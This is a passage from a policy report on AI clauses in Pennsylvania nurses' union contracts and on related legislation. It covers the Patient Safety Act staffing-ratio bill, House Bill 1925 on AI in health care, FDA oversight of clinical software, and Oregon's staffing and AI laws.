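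The AI clause's first test within Allegheny Health Network (AHN) should come in 2027. West Penn's nurses ratified a three-year contract in September 2024, so it probably expires around September 2027. Allegheny Valley settled in the same week, and if its contract is also for three years, it will expire at about the same time. AHN is putting the same cameras and software into hospitals across its network, so it would struggle to explain why nurses at Allegheny General need protection from AI and those at West Penn don't. If West Penn's nurses ask for the clause in 2027 and fail to get it, Yobbi's argument will look much weaker.

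Magee is a harder case because it has no staffing ratios for an AI clause to protect. A copied promise that AI won't undermine ratios would mean little until the contract also set them. Yobbi's argument also gives UPMC a reason to hold out, because a concession that costs little for 900 nurses could be expensive if nurses at its other hospitals demanded the same.

Unions outside health care may also supply contract language. *Professor Claude?* (Franklin, 2026) reported that faculty, graduate students and staff at the University of Pittsburgh are seeking AI protections through their unions. On November 10 the staff union, which is still negotiating its first contract, made proposals on management rights, layoffs and work reserved for its members, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Contract Negotiations Update* (2026). The update doesn't mention AI, but such articles could restrict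 its use, since giving a clerk's work to software raises much the same question as giving it to a contractor.

### What nurses have without a contract

Federal law protects nurses who act together even if they have no union. A hospital can't lawfully fire two nurses for jointly complaining about a sepsis alert. But it can ignore the complaint, and it doesn't have to tell them what software it is buying. Medicare requires hospitals to have adequate numbers of nurses but sets no nurse-to-patient ratio. Pennsylvania restricts mandatory overtime and protects health workers who report safety incidents from retaliation. None of these rules lets a nurse refuse a sixth patient assigned because software rated the shift manageable.

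Magee's nurses have more protection because they have chosen a union. While UPMC and the union negotiate, UPMC generally can't change working conditions on its own. Before introducing software that set patient loads, it would have to bargain until they agreed or reached a genuine deadlock. In this respect, Magee's nurses may be better placed than nurses whose contract gives management broad rights over technology. Magee's nurses can also strike, because no contract forbids it.

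This protection preserves existing conditions, however bad they are. If UPMC already assigns a nurse two women in labor, it may keep doing so. It could also argue that a rollout it began before the election is one of those conditions.

Legislation could apply to nurses whether or not they have a union. The table compares the main laws and bills with what a contract can do.

| Law or bill | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | What a contract can add |
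|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Act (not passed) | Hospitals | State health department | Stricter ratios, and arbitration |
| Pennsylvania's House Bill 1925 (not passed) | Health care facilities, insurers and Medicaid plans | Three state departments and the attorney general | Back pay, and rules on scheduling software |
| Federal rules on medical devices | Mainly software makers | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Rules on how a hospital uses the software |
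| Oregon's limit on AI posing as a provider | Those who offer the AI | State authorities | Protection of nurses' jobs |
| Oregon's staffing law | Hospitals | Oregon Health Authority | Extra pay for short-staffed shifts |

### Pennsylvania's staffing-ratio bill

The Patient Safety Act would set a maximum number of patients per nurse for each type of hospital unit. The state House passed it on June 28, 2023, by 119 votes to 84, with 19 Republicans in favor, according to *The Patient Safety Act* (2024) by PASNAP, a union of Pennsylvania nurses and other health workers. The bill then stalled in the Senate, where earlier versions had also failed.

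The act made little visible progress in the session that ended on November 30, 2026. In July, the Pennsylvania State Nurses Association's page on it still linked to memos seeking co-sponsors and gave no bill number. Penn LDI's *Pennsylvania Nurses Are Overloaded, Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) reports that Thomas Mehaffie, the Republican who sponsored the 2023 bill, said through a spokesperson that he "absolutely" intends to introduce it again in the next session.

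A law limiting nurses to four patients each would require many hospitals to hire. Medical and surgical units in Pennsylvania average 5.9 patients per nurse, and some hospitals report nine, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. At that average, four nurses care for about 24 patients, and the law would require six nurses for the same number.

Researchers at the institute estimate that moving these units toward four patients per nurse could save more than $305 million a year through shorter stays and lower turnover. Hospitals reply that they can't find enough nurses, especially in rural areas, and may not be able to afford them with Medicaid cuts coming. The projected savings don't fully resolve these objections, because a hospital has to pay the extra nurses before it saves any money.

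Allegheny General's nurses already have ratios in their contract, so such a law would mainly be a backstop for them. It would still apply after the contract expires in 2029, and the hospital could not bargain it away. The contract would remain useful because the union can take a violation to arbitration without waiting for a state inspector. UPMC's nonunion nurses would gain much more from the law because they have no ratios.

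A federal ratio bill is also pending. Four senators introduced it in May 2025, and it will expire with the current Congress in early January unless it passes.

### Pennsylvania's bill on AI in health care

Representative Arvind Venkat, a physician and Democrat from Allegheny County, introduced House Bill 1925 in October 2025 with three other Democrats and a Republican. The House passed it by 144 votes to 59 on September 30, 2026, and the Senate sent it to a committee on October 14, according to LegiScan's *PA HB1925*. It was still in committee in early November. By then, lawmakers had largely finished their work for the session, leaving many bipartisan proposals to fail, according to *Bipartisan bills set to fail as PA legislature wraps its session* (Caruso, Huangpu and White, 2026). The bill has therefore almost certainly lapsed, and its supporters will have to start again in January.

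The May 2026 committee version of the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1925* (2026) comes close to the protection of clinical judgment that nurses have sought in contracts. Under this version, AI could not supersede a human provider's clinical decision, and a hospital could not penalize a nurse "solely for exercising independent judgment" that differs from the software's recommendation. The hospital would also have to tell patients when it used AI in clinical decisions, review each system's performance at least every three months, and certify its compliance every year. The House amended the bill again before passing it, so the final wording may differ.

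Fines would be up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $10,000 for a deliberate one, capped at $250,000 a year for each hospital. But the chapter on hospitals provides no compensation for the nurse. If Allegheny General suspended a nurse for overriding a fall alert, the state could fine the hospital, but she would need the grievance procedure to recover her pay. The word "solely" also leaves a loophole for the hospital, as it did in Kaleida's proposal.

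The exemptions are a larger gap. The May version exempts scheduling tools and "scribe applications", a term that covers ambient documentation, so it would leave out the software most likely to affect staffing ratios. It also exempts "validated, static decision-support tools" without defining "static". A hospital could argue that a sepsis model is static if it doesn't change between updates, which would remove one of the most important predictive alerts from the law.

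PASNAP supports the bill, and its president testified for it in December 2025. The state's hospital association, HAP, raised concerns about penalties and wanted common rules across the industry, according to its *House Committee Hearing Focuses on AI in Health Care*. Common rules would help a network like AHN, which could otherwise face different AI clauses at each unionized hospital.

Legislators who support limits on AI don't always support staffing ratios. Venkat was one of the few House Democrats who did not back the 2023 staffing bill, the Bucks County Beacon reported. Allegheny General's nurses have bargained for both protections in one agreement, but in the legislature each protection depends on a separate bill and a different coalition.

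### Federal rules and laws in other states

The FDA regulates some clinical software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that supports a clinician's decision if it meets several conditions, including that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation. In 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software warning of urgent conditions such as sepsis was a device. It revised that guidance in January 2026.

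FDA clearance concerns whether a product is safe and effective for its stated purpose, not how many patients a nurse should have or what happens to her if she disagrees with the product. ATA Action (2025), a telehealth lobbying group, asked Pennsylvania's legislators to exempt any AI that the FDA or another federal agency had cleared, arguing that federal oversight already existed and that Colorado's AI law had a similar exemption. The exemption would avoid a second review of the same software, but it would also remove the bill's protection for a nurse who overrode a cleared tool. The May version of the bill did not include the exemption.

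The federal government may also try to restrict state laws. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to limit states' authority over AI, and the Pennsylvania House committee held its hearing on Venkat's bill the following week, according to the Pennsylvania House Democrats' *House Communications & Technology Committee holds hearing on bill to establish guardrails*. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but it can lead to lawsuits against one. A union contract is less exposed to this kind of federal action because it is a private agreement under federal labor law.

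Other states have moved faster than Pennsylvania. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff counted 247 bills on AI and health introduced in at least 41 states since 2023. Stateline's *As AI Enters Exam Rooms, States Step up Oversight* (2025) reports that Oregon and Nevada are among the states that bar AI from presenting itself as a health care provider. Nevada also bars companies from offering AI that does mental health work that would count as professional care if a person did it.

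Oregon's rule bars companies from marketing a chatbot as a registered nurse, which protects patients who might otherwise be misled. The rule would not have saved the 12 jobs at Montefiore, because nobody claimed that Datavant's software was a nurse. Oregon's staffing law, whose last phase took effect in 2026, probably does more to limit AI's effects on hospital nurses, because a hospital there can buy any scheduling software it likes but must still meet the legal ratio.
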